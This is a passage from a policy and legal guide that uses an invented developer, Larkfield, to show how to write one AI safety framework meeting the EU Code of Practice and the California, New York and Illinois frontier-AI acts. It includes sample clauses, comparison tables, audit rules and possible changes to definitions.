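Larkfield, an invented developer, has $2 billion in annual revenue and sells two models in Europe and the United States: Wren, trained with 7 × 10^25 operations, and Heron, trained with 3 × 10^26. Larkfield has signed the Code, so its EU framework must cover both models, but its state framework only has to cover Heron.

The state acts penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, even if the law did not require the commitment it broke. Publishing the EU framework and using it in the states too would be the easiest option, but it would make the commitments that Larkfield made to satisfy the EU enforceable in up to three states.

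The Code's rule on testing time shows how this could go wrong. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to give evaluation teams adequate time, and gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks. Suppose Larkfield writes, "We give evaluators at least 20 business days for every risk," then allows only 12 for three of Heron's risks because the tests are simple. The AI Office might accept this because the 20 days are only an example, but in the United States Larkfield has broken its framework.

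If a court counted each of the three risks as a separate violation, the maximum penalties would be $3 million in California and $7 million in New York, where the limit rises from $1 million to $3 million after the first violation. Illinois could add $7 million once its framework duty applies in 2028. The $17 million total is less than 1 percent of Larkfield's revenue, and the actual penalties would depend on how severe the violations were. A public lawsuit over broken safety promises might harm the company more than the penalties would.

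Good faith would not necessarily protect Larkfield. The acts exempt reasonable, good-faith statements from the ban on misleading statements, but they have no such exemption for failing to follow a framework. If Larkfield knew about the shorter tests and still announced that it had followed its framework, it would probably have broken both rules.

Larkfield could argue that states can't enforce the purely European parts of the document. The state acts define a frontier AI framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and it has to apply to frontier models. A promise to test Wren for election manipulation doesn't concern catastrophic risks or frontier models, so it arguably isn't part of the state framework even if it is in the same document. An attorney general could reply that Larkfield published the whole document as its framework. Larkfield's argument is much weaker for a promise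 about Heron's weapons risks, even if only the EU required that promise.

Some of the Code's vocabulary is risky to copy. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, and the Code defines that term as going beyond best practice. The AI Office can use the Code's principle of proportionality to interpret such words sensibly, but an American court would have only Larkfield's published sentence and the state act.

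Larkfield can reduce the risk by promising procedures it controls instead of results it can't guarantee. For example, it could replace "We ensure that our models pose only acceptable risks" with "Before release, our risk committee decides in writing whether the remaining risks are acceptable, and we release the model only if it decides that they are." The new wording still meets the Code's rule, which depends on the signatory's own determination that the risks are acceptable.

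This caution harms the public if developers take it too far. The state laws exist partly to make safety practices visible, and a company that removes every specific commitment from its framework gives outsiders little to check.

### Four ways to organise the document

Larkfield could use the broadest definition everywhere and apply every law's requirements to every model. Its engineers would run one set of tests, and nobody would have to decide whether an attack was more likely to injure 45 people or 55. If more training took Wren past 10^26 operations, Larkfield would already have the required procedures in place.

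This design creates the most promises that the states can enforce. It also applies EU procedures where the EU doesn't require them, such as to a research model that Larkfield never intends to sell. And it fails if the drafter assumes that the EU's definition is the broadest on every point. The Code's four named risks do not clearly cover theft by an unsupervised agent, and EU law may not cover a model that stays inside the company, so the framework has to combine the definitions.

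Larkfield could write **a common core with an annex for each law**. The core would describe what Larkfield does for all the laws, such as testing for weapons capabilities and protecting model weights. Because the state definitions match, the core could also be the complete state framework, with one large annex for the EU. That arrangement would show more clearly which promises Larkfield intends the states to enforce.

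The drawback is more cross-references, and staff may read the core and forget the annex. The design fails if the two parts give different instructions for the same model. Suppose the core requires the risk committee to "consider" Heron's risks before release, but the EU annex forbids release unless the committee finds them acceptable. The document needs a rule that the stricter instruction applies to models on the EU market. That rule would often govern the American release too, because Larkfield would want to launch Heron everywhere on the same day.

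**One internal definition and a table.** Larkfield could define its own term, such as "severe harm", and use it throughout, with a table showing how the term covers each part of each legal definition. Staff would have only one term to learn, and a small change in the law might require changing only the table.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) does something similar for a hypothetical developer. It covers the Code and SB 53 in a single document, with a key that marks which passages come from each. However, it uses the EU's term "systemic risk" throughout, and the four risks it always assesses come from the Code. A developer that copied the example would have to check that it also covered crimes by unsupervised models, which the state laws include. METR warns that the example may not fully comply with either text.

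The table needs a row for each element of each definition, because the design fails if Larkfield's internal term is narrower than the law on even one point. If the term counted only deaths, for example, a table that simply listed it as covering California's definition would hide the fact that it leaves out injuries. If Larkfield publishes the table, a careless entry could also be a misleading statement.

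Larkfield could keep its enforceable commitments in a legal document separate from, and shorter than, its voluntary policy. Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen versions of this design. The voluntary policy could set ambitious goals or explain Larkfield's views on extreme risks, and the company could revise it as its thinking changed without having to amend the legal document each time.

But Larkfield would have to keep two accounts of the same work consistent. If the policy describes monthly tests and the legal document describes yearly ones, at least one may mislead the public about how the company manages catastrophic risk. Staff would also have to follow the legal document, not just the voluntary policy, because the states require a developer to implement the framework it publishes. An attorney general might argue that the policy is itself a frontier AI framework, because the statutory definition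 depends on a document's contents, not its title.

For Larkfield, a core with an EU annex is probably the best choice. The three state definitions are nearly identical, while the EU adds a second model, more kinds of harm and a stricter rule on release. Larkfield should also keep an element-by-element table as a drafting tool, even if it doesn't publish the table. A developer would have less reason to divide the document if all its models exceeded 10^26 operations and it were willing to apply its EU commitments everywhere.

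### The ten state topics and the EU Code

The law firm Freshfields says that companies that already meet the EU's rules for general-purpose models are well placed to comply with California's, but warns them to note the differences. The table compares the states' ten required topics with the Code.

| State topic | Closest part of the Code | What an EU framework may lack |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Standards and best practices** | The framework must be state of the art; signatories may be able to rely on international standards | An account of which standards the developer uses and how |
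| **2. Capability thresholds** | Measurable risk tiers, including one the model has not reached | Tiers for unsupervised murder, assault, extortion and theft |
| **3. Safeguards based on test results** | Safety and security measures for each tier | Usually nothing, if the tiers cover the state harms |
| **4. Review before release or extensive internal use** | Development, release or use may proceed only if the risks are acceptable | The same review for models that never reach the EU market |
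| **5. Outside assessors** | Independent evaluators, with exceptions, and outside security reviews where appropriate | How outsiders assess the safeguards as well as the model |
| **6. Updating the framework** | A description of the update process | How the developer decides that a modified model needs a new transparency report |
| **7. Security of unreleased weights** | A security goal and detailed protections | Protections for a model that the Code exempts because a more capable one is free to download |
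| **8. Critical safety incidents** | A separate commitment on serious incidents | Any description of incident response, and the states' own definition of an incident |
| **9. Internal governance** | Responsibilities for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking risk | Usually nothing |
| **10. Risks from internal use** | Loss of control, and the provider's own use of a model | Misuse by employees, and risks from models that stay inside the company |

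The gap on incidents is easy to miss because the Code has detailed rules on serious incidents, but they are in Commitment 9, separate from the commitment on the framework. METR interprets the framework's required "high-level description" of risk assessment and mitigation as covering only Commitments 2 to 6, from identifying risks to securing the model. A signatory could therefore have a good incident procedure that its EU framework doesn't mention. If it published that framework in California, the framework would lack a required topic.

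METR's revision of its example points to the gap on internal use. The August 2025 version, based on the Code, had no section on internal-use risk reports. METR added one in the November version, which also draws on SB 53.

There are gaps in the other direction too. The Code requires a framework to include several things that are not among the states' ten topics:

- the points during a model's life at which the developer runs quicker tests, and why it chose them;
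- its justification for its acceptance criteria;
- estimates of when its models will reach higher tiers;
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, and how.

These items are better in Larkfield's EU annex than in its core. METR's example includes a quick test each time effective compute doubles. If Larkfield counted from 10^25 operations, a training run for a model like Heron would pass four doublings before it finished at 3 × 10^26. If the promise to run these tests were in the state framework, each missed test could violate state law. The estimates also reveal business plans, and the Code lets signatories remove sensitive commercial information from the summary they publish.

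The EU's timetable will often determine when Larkfield has to finish drafting. A signatory must approve its framework internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. With the two weeks allowed for notification, a developer without a framework could have only six weeks in all.

### "Approaches" and "handles in detail"

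California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. An approach could be a general principle, but "handles" suggests a description of what the developer actually does.

The difference may well be small. New York amended its act to bring it closer to California's, and Morrison Foerster concludes that the two laws mandate "identical" frameworks. However, courts often presume that legislators chose different words for a reason, and New York's legislators copied almost everything around the phrase "in detail". That phrase is harder to dismiss than the change of verb, and the state's new office might make a rule on how much detail is enough.

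Consider a sentence on outside assessors that might satisfy California:

> We use independent experts to assess catastrophic risks where appropriate.

It describes an approach, but doesn't state who chooses the experts or what they examine. A version for New York could read:

> When a frontier model reaches tier 2 for any risk, our head of safety asks at least one independent evaluator to test the model and its safeguards before release. The evaluator must not have a financial interest in Larkfield. If we cannot find a qualified evaluator within 20 business days, the head of safety records the reason, and the risk committee considers the missing evaluation when deciding whether to release the model.

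The longer version also works in California and Illinois, so Larkfield doesn't need two texts. But the added detail is enforceable in those states too. If the head of safety forgets to record the reason, Larkfield has broken its framework in California, even though California law doesn't require that much detail. Larkfield should describe exceptions as carefully as rules. This exception follows the one in the Code, which requires an early search for evaluators and an allowance for the extra uncertainty.

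New York's wording seems to require enough detail for a reader to understand who does what, when and on what basis. A developer can provide that without publishing every test score, and all three acts allow it to redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security.

### Sample clauses for Larkfield

Part A of these example clauses is the core, and Part B is the EU annex. A complete framework would need many more clauses.

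**Scope**

> Part A applies to every foundation model we have trained or begun to train, released or not, if we have used or intend to use more than 10^26 operations to train it. Heron is currently the only such model. Part B applies to every general-purpose model we sell or intend to offer in the EU, if we have used or expect to use more than 10^25 operations to train it or if the European Commission has designated it. These models are currently Wren and Heron. Part B applies the procedures in Part A to them and adds further procedures. Part A is our frontier AI framework under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Parts A and B together are our Safety and Security Framework under the EU Code of Practice.

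Wren is clearly outside Part A for now. Even if its true training compute were 30 percent above Larkfield's estimate, the total would be 9.1 × 10^25 operations. But if Larkfield decides to train Wren with another 4 × 10^25 operations, Part A will apply as soon as the extra training begins, without an amendment to the clause.

The last paragraph supports Larkfield's argument that the states can't enforce Part B, but it may not be enough. A company can't narrow a statutory definition by labelling its documents, and Part B also contains promises about Heron's most dangerous capabilities. The label should help most with promises about Wren and about manipulation.

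Part B may also cover Wren earlier than EU law requires. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. If Wren is one of those models, Larkfield could add a date when Part B starts to apply to it.

**Harm**

> In Part A, "catastrophic risk" has the meaning given in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. To identify such risks, we assess whether a model could (a) help someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; (b) carry out a cyberattack or help someone do so; (c) kill, assault, extort or steal without meaningful human oversight; or (d) evade our control or its user's. We do not dismiss a risk only because the most likely incident would harm 50 people or fewer. In Part B, "systemic risk" has the meaning in Article 3(65)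 of the EU AI Act. We assess the four systemic risks that the Code of Practice specifies, as the Code defines them, and any others we identify.

The clause uses the legal definitions for the legal terms, which avoids errors in paraphrasing the casualty and damage figures. For the tests, it uses a simpler list with no minimum level of harm, so testers don't have to forecast casualties before deciding whether to test a capability.

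The list is slightly broader than the state definition because it includes cyberattacks that a person supervises. Larkfield would therefore promise the states an assessment they don't require. That seems acceptable, since much the same tests would show whether a model could attack alone or help a person do it. Harmful manipulation needs quite different tests, so it is only in Part B.

**Thresholds**

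> For each kind of conduct in the harm clause, we define at least two capability tiers, including one that none of our models has reached. Annex 1 gives the tests and scores for each tier. A model reaches tier 2 for weapons if non-specialists who use it complete a harmless substitute for a weapons task at least twice as often as those who use the internet without an AI model. We treat a model as having reached a tier if a score is at least 80 percent of the threshold. Before we release a model that has reached a tier, or use it extensively inside the company, the risk committee must review the test results and decide in writing that the safeguards for that tier are adequate. For models under Part B, we also define tiers for harmful manipulation, and we proceed only if the committee determines that each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable under the criteria in Part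 B.

Suppose 10 percent of non-specialists complete the substitute task with the internet alone. The threshold is then 20 percent, and with the margin, Larkfield applies tier 2 safeguards from 16 percent. The comparison group uses no AI model, to match the state laws' exclusion for public information.

This test is measurable, as the Code requires, but expensive. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 200 people in each group to distinguish a success rate of 20 percent from one of 10 percent, so Larkfield shouldn't promise one for every update. Annex 1 could start with a cheaper set of laboratory questions and require the trial only for models that score above a stated level.

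Cyber tiers can be cheaper to test. In the August 2025 version of METR's example, a model reaches the tier if it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. METR includes its tiers as illustrations and does not claim that their safeguards are sufficient.

The table shows how each clause meets each law.

| Clause | EU AI Act and Code | California, and Illinois from 2028 | New York from 2027 |
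|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Covers Wren, Heron and any model the Commission designates | Covers Heron and any unreleased model above 10^26 operations | Same as California; naming the model adds detail |
| **Harm** | Uses the Act's definition and includes the four specified risks and the provider's own search | Uses the statutory definition and covers all the listed conduct | Same as California; the list shows what Larkfield looks for |
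| **Thresholds** | Provides measurable tiers, a margin for error and a decision on whether risks are acceptable | Describes how Larkfield sets thresholds and reviews safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Adds a specific test, a decision-maker and a written decision |

Larkfield could shorten the thresholds clause for California and Illinois by leaving out the weapons test and the 80 percent rule. But it would then be relying on a generous reading of "in detail" in New York, and would have to put the test and the rule in Part B for the EU. Keeping them in Part A is safer if Larkfield is confident it can follow them for every frontier model. If it isn't, it should change the test before publishing the framework.

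## Checking the framework and revising it when definitions change

A framework can quote every definition correctly and still give the wrong result for a particular model or incident. The best way to find these errors is to invent borderline cases, work out what each law requires, and check whether the framework gives the same answer. A developer needs to repeat this check whenever a definition changes. The EU, California and New York each have their own procedures for changing definitions.

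### Running borderline cases through the text

Larkfield, the invented developer from the previous section, could start with about a dozen cases that fall just above or below the legal thresholds. The framework's drafter writes down the legally correct answer for each case. Two colleagues who didn't help draft the framework then work out their own answers using only its text. If both give the same wrong answer, the text has an error. If they disagree, the text is ambiguous. If neither can find a clause that applies, the framework is missing one.

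The table lists typical faults with a case that exposes each one.

| Fault | Test case | How the fault shows |
|---|---|---|
| **A model that only the EU covers is missing** | A model with 7 × 10^25 operations, on sale in the EU | No clause requires anyone to assess it |
| **The harm figure is too high** | A nerve gas attack that kills 20 people and seriously injures 31 | The colleagues call the attack too small, although 51 casualties are enough in the states |
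| **A state exclusion applies to the whole document** | A model gives weapons advice that is also in textbooks | The colleagues exclude the risk in the EU too, where the law has no such exclusion |
| **An EU exclusion applies to the whole document** | A research model with 2 × 10^26 operations that never leaves the company | The colleagues find no duties, although the state laws cover internal models |
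| **A revenue date is missing** | A frontier developer that earns $480 million in 2026 and $620 million in 2027 | The compliance calendar has no framework ready for 1 January 2028 |
| **Conduct that only the states list is missing** | An unsupervised agent that steals $1.2 billion by impersonating directors | No capability tier covers it |

Harm figures are often wrong because a drafter relied on an outdated summary. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden, gives New York's casualty threshold as 100 people, a figure from text that New York has since replaced. A test case with 51 casualties would reveal this mistake, but one with 500 would not, because it exceeds both the old and new thresholds.

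Exclusions are usually misapplied because of where they appear in the document. If the exclusion for public information is in a general list of definitions, staff will apply it everywhere. Larkfield's harm clause avoids this by giving catastrophic risk its statutory meaning in Part A, the core of the framework, and systemic risk its own meaning in Part B, the EU annex.

The developer in the revenue example becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028 and needs a framework that day. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, its duty to hire an auditor begins 90 days later, on 31 March. Illinois also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee, much as New York does, but they must renew the Illinois statement every year instead of every two. Both filing duties start on 1 January 2027 for companies that are already large.

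Larkfield's own scope clause has two faults that these tests would catch. Part B applies to general-purpose models that "we sell or intend to offer in the EU", which leaves out a model that Larkfield already gives away there, even though EU law also covers free models.

The other fault concerns models that Larkfield builds on someone else's. Suppose it takes a model that another company trained with 2 × 10^25 operations and adds 8 × 10^24 of its own. That is 40 percent of the original compute, above the European Commission's one-third limit, so Larkfield becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model with a total of 2.8 × 10^25. But Part B counts only the compute that "we have used", which is below 10^25, so the clause misses the model. A better version would be:

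> Part B applies to every general-purpose model that has systemic risk under Article 51 of the AI Act, if we are its provider and we supply it or intend to supply it in the EU, free or for payment. We treat a model as having systemic risk if its total training compute, including compute that earlier developers used, exceeds 10^25 operations, or if the European Commission has designated it. Part B currently applies to Wren and Heron.

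Test cases are good at finding faults in definitions but not at finding commitments that staff don't keep. To find those, Larkfield can ask who carries out each commitment and what record proves it. If the framework says that the risk committee decides in writing before each release, someone should be able to produce the written decision for Heron's last release. If nobody can, Larkfield has to change either its practice or the framework's wording, preferably before an audit.

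### What the Illinois audit tests

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Illinois act. That section contains the duties to publish, follow and review a framework, to publish transparency reports, and to send the state summaries of risks from internal use. It also bans misleading statements and sets rules for redactions.

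Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering all of the developer's obligations under the act, but the bill's wording is narrower. Incident reporting, registration and employee protection are in other sections. LegiScan's legislative history of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists no House amendment to the text the Senate passed, so the narrower wording does not seem to be left over from an earlier draft.

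The audit can still cover some of a developer's work on incidents, because a framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them. If Larkfield promises in its framework that its incident team will meet within 12 hours, the auditor has to check whether it did. The audit does not cover whether Larkfield reported the incident to Illinois within the legal limit of 72 hours, unless Larkfield promises that in its framework too.

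The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act, and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may insist that the auditor read sensitive documents on its premises and take no copies. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section, describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

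Illinois lets developers set their own capability thresholds, so a developer with lax thresholds could pass an audit by applying them faithfully. A developer with demanding thresholds might still fail if its records are poor.

A favourable report also doesn't protect the developer from a lawsuit. Suppose Larkfield releases ten versions of Heron in a year, and its risk committee approves nine in writing but forgets the tenth. The auditor could reasonably find substantial compliance and list the tenth release as a deviation. But the penalty clause applies to a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and it doesn't include the word "substantially". Illinois could sue over the tenth release, and so could California and New York, whose attorneys general can read about the deviation on Larkfield's website.

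When one document serves several laws, the auditor's conclusion formally applies only to Illinois. It is still good evidence for California, which requires the same ten topics and imposes the same duty to follow the framework. It is weaker evidence for New York, because an Illinois auditor has no reason to decide whether the framework describes each topic "in detail". It establishes very little for the EU, because the auditor does not judge whether Larkfield's systemic risks are acceptable and does not need to look at manipulation.

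The auditor must decide which promises belong to the Illinois framework. Promises about Wren or about manipulation should fall outside the audit, but promises in Part B about Heron's weapons risks may fall within it. The audit report must already describe the methods used, so Larkfield should ask the auditor to list the clauses tested. Larkfield could also pay for separate conclusions on New York's wording and the EU annex, so that nobody mistakes one conclusion for another.

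Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the duty begins. Larkfield has good reason to do one in 2027, when California and New York can already penalise it for breaking the framework.

New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May and sent to committee, would require a yearly check by a third-party verifier. The verifier would test compliance and report where the framework needs more clarity and detail, whether the redactions are lawful, and whether the developer's statements conflict with the findings. From 2029, developers could use only state-accredited verifiers, so an Illinois auditor without New York accreditation could not also do the New York check.

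### How each definition can change

No regulator in the three jurisdictions can change the main definitions on its own. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold but not the definition of systemic risk.

| Definition | Who can change it | Next scheduled step |
|---|---|---|
| **EU compute threshold** | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | None |
| **EU definition of systemic risk** | Parliament and the Council | None |
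| **California: frontier model, frontier developer, large frontier developer** | The legislature | Recommendations due by 1 January 2027, then yearly |
| **California: catastrophic risk** | The legislature | None |
| **New York: all definitions** | The legislature | Yearly reports from 1 January 2028, with any recommendations |
| **Illinois: all definitions** | The legislature | Yearly reports, the first due by 1 January 2029, with any recommendations |

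**The EU.** The Commission would change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that amends specified parts of a law without the full legislative procedure. Article 51 of the AI Act allows this when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it necessary. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three, so developers should usually have a few months' warning.

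The Commission can use the same procedure to add benchmarks or change the Annex XIII criteria for designating models. Changing the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) would take new legislation. A revision of the Code of Practice could add or remove one of its four named risks, which might matter as much to a signatory as a change to the definition.

**California.** The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due within weeks. They must address whether the definition of a frontier model still applies to models at the frontier, and whether the definition of a large frontier developer still applies to "well-resourced" ones. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, the department has to weigh:

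- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law or guidance;
- the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies;
- how early a developer can tell that the law will cover it;
- how simple it is to decide whether the law covers a model or developer;
- how easily outsiders can check.

No single test does well on all of these criteria, since compute is hard for outsiders to verify and benchmark scores come too late. They seem to support keeping a compute threshold, perhaps at a different number or with better disclosure.

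If a federal law or regulation defines one of these terms, the department "shall align" its recommendation with that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. The act does not require this for EU definitions, so California is more likely to adopt federal definitions than EU ones. The legislature can still reject the department's recommendations.

In *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say California's most important early decisions include which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They expect these choices to shape for years how the state manages risk. The report's summary proposes no new compute or revenue figure.

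Its reasoning still bears on where the figures should be set. The Carnegie paper treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy, with companies disclosing what they do and the government checking it. On that view, exempting a company also means losing most of the evidence it would provide. That is an argument for applying at least some disclosure duties to start-ups that have trained frontier models but earn less than $500 million. The paper also warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective rules.

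They add that California will need to respond to AI that fully automates AI research. This could eventually affect the definition of harm, because the conduct SB 53 lists does not include automated research. Larkfield would then need a new capability tier as well as a new definition.

**New York.** The statute lets the state's new office within the Department of Financial Services make rules, but does not give it power to amend the definitions in Section 1420. In the New York State Senate's text, Section 1429 authorises rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It also lets the office consider extra reporting and publication requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks.

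The office could probably issue a rule clarifying what counts as gross revenue or as describing something "in detail", because the statute leaves those points open. It could not lower the 10^26 threshold to 10^25, because a rule cannot contradict the statute that authorises it. A rule defining "serious injury" as any injury needing a hospital visit would be less clear-cut, and a court might have to decide whether the office was interpreting the term or changing it.

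The office can recommend larger changes to the article in its yearly report to the governor and legislative leaders. Unlike California's review, its recommendations can cover catastrophic risk.

**Illinois** has a similar yearly report but no matching clause on general rulemaking. Cities there cannot add their own definitions, because the act reserves regulation of frontier models to the state.

The three states' definitions may diverge, since each legislature acts separately. If California lowered its threshold to 5 × 10^25 and the others kept theirs, Wren would become a frontier model only in California, and Part A's single figure would be wrong for that state. Larkfield could use the lowest figure for all three states or list each state's threshold, which would make the clause longer.

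### Federal definitions and preemption

Congress could change more of these definitions at once than any state could, by defining frontier models nationally and preempting (overriding) state laws. It had not passed such a law by early December 2026, but members had produced three proposals since June.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports the draft's most disputed feature, which would preempt state laws for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the draft also covers subjects such as workforce development and international standards. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but argued that Congress should not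 pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

In July, the same two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which went to two House committees. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the June draft. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports that the bill sets the compute threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations, as the states do, but lets officials adjust it by rule. The Commerce Department would therefore have the power over definitions that New York's office lacks.

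Under the bill, large developers would have to publish and follow a framework, and the very largest would also need auditors licensed by the government. The bill's text, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines "AI-related development expenditures", which suggests that it measures size at least partly by spending. A start-up with high costs and few sales might then have duties under the bill that it would avoid under the states' revenue test.

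The federal act could also raise the penalty for breaking a commitment. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day. If Larkfield broke a commitment for 30 days, it could owe up to $30 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court counted the breach as one violation. State attorneys general who opted in could enforce the federal act.

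Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill to override state AI laws. The bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so drafters had no definition to compare.

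H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors could then reintroduce it, but it would have to start again in committee.

Executive orders have not displaced the state definitions either. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Such an order can lead to lawsuits, but only Congress or a court can stop a state from enforcing its statute. Illinois passed its act five months later, despite what Levi and colleagues call strong opposition from the administration.

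Larkfield should therefore keep Part A as it is until a federal law takes effect. Even then, deleting it might be unwise. If Congress preempted the state laws for only three years, the state duties could return afterward. If the federal threshold were also 10^26, most of Part A's scope clause could stay, with the federal law named in place of the three state laws.

### If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26

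If the Commission adopted a delegated act raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, and neither Parliament nor the Council objected, Wren (7 × 10^25) would fall below it and Heron (3 × 10^26) would remain above it. The table shows what Larkfield would change.

| Part of the framework | Change |
|---|---|
| **Part A, scope** | None, because it already starts at 10^26 |
| **Part B, scope** | Replace 10^25 with 10^26 and remove Wren from the list |
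| **Harm clause** | None, because the definition of systemic risk is the same |
| **Thresholds clause** | None in the wording, but the manipulation tiers now apply only to Heron |
| **Schedule of quick tests** | Decide whether to keep counting from 10^25 |

If Part B referred to "the compute threshold in Article 51" without giving a number, Larkfield would only need to update the list of models when the threshold changed. But staff would have to look up the threshold, and some would remember the old one. Larkfield could give both the reference and the current number, and add that the law prevails if they differ.

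The schedule of quick tests is easy to overlook. If Larkfield counted doublings of compute from 10^26 instead of 10^25, it would test Heron once during training instead of four times. Larkfield should keep counting from 10^25, because the EU has changed only which models it presumes to be risky, and Heron is no safer than before.

Larkfield also shouldn't remove Wren just because it falls below the threshold, since Article 51 can still cover such a model. Larkfield should first ask the AI Office to confirm Wren's status. The basic duties for all general-purpose models would continue either way.

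Larkfield also couldn't merge the two scope clauses just because the thresholds now matched. The EU counts compute used to generate private synthetic data, which the state laws don't mention. A model that used 9.5 × 10^25 operations for training and 10^25 for such data would total 1.05 × 10^26 under the EU rules, but might be below the threshold under the state laws.

**Publication.** Under all three state acts, a large developer that makes a material modification to its frontier AI framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The acts don't define "material". Larkfield could argue that nothing is due, because Part A is its state framework and hasn't changed. But an attorney general might treat the whole document as the framework, and a short explanation costs little. It could read:

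> On 1 June, the EU raised the compute threshold at which it presumes that a model has systemic risk. Wren is below the new threshold, so we have removed it from Part B. The AI Office has confirmed that Wren is not currently classified as a model with systemic risk. Our commitments for Heron, and all of Part A, are unchanged.

Larkfield should not add that Wren is safe. The change in the law is not evidence that it is, and unsupported reassurance could mislead the public.

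The 30 days run from the date Larkfield modifies its framework, not from the change in EU law. If the new threshold applies from 1 June and the company adopts its revised framework on 10 June, it has until 10 July to publish. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory must give the AI Office access to an updated framework within five business days of confirming it, with a changelog that explains what changed and why.

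Larkfield could also leave Wren in Part B voluntarily, and would then have nothing to justify. This might be simpler if it plans to train Wren further, since that could take the model above both the EU and state thresholds.
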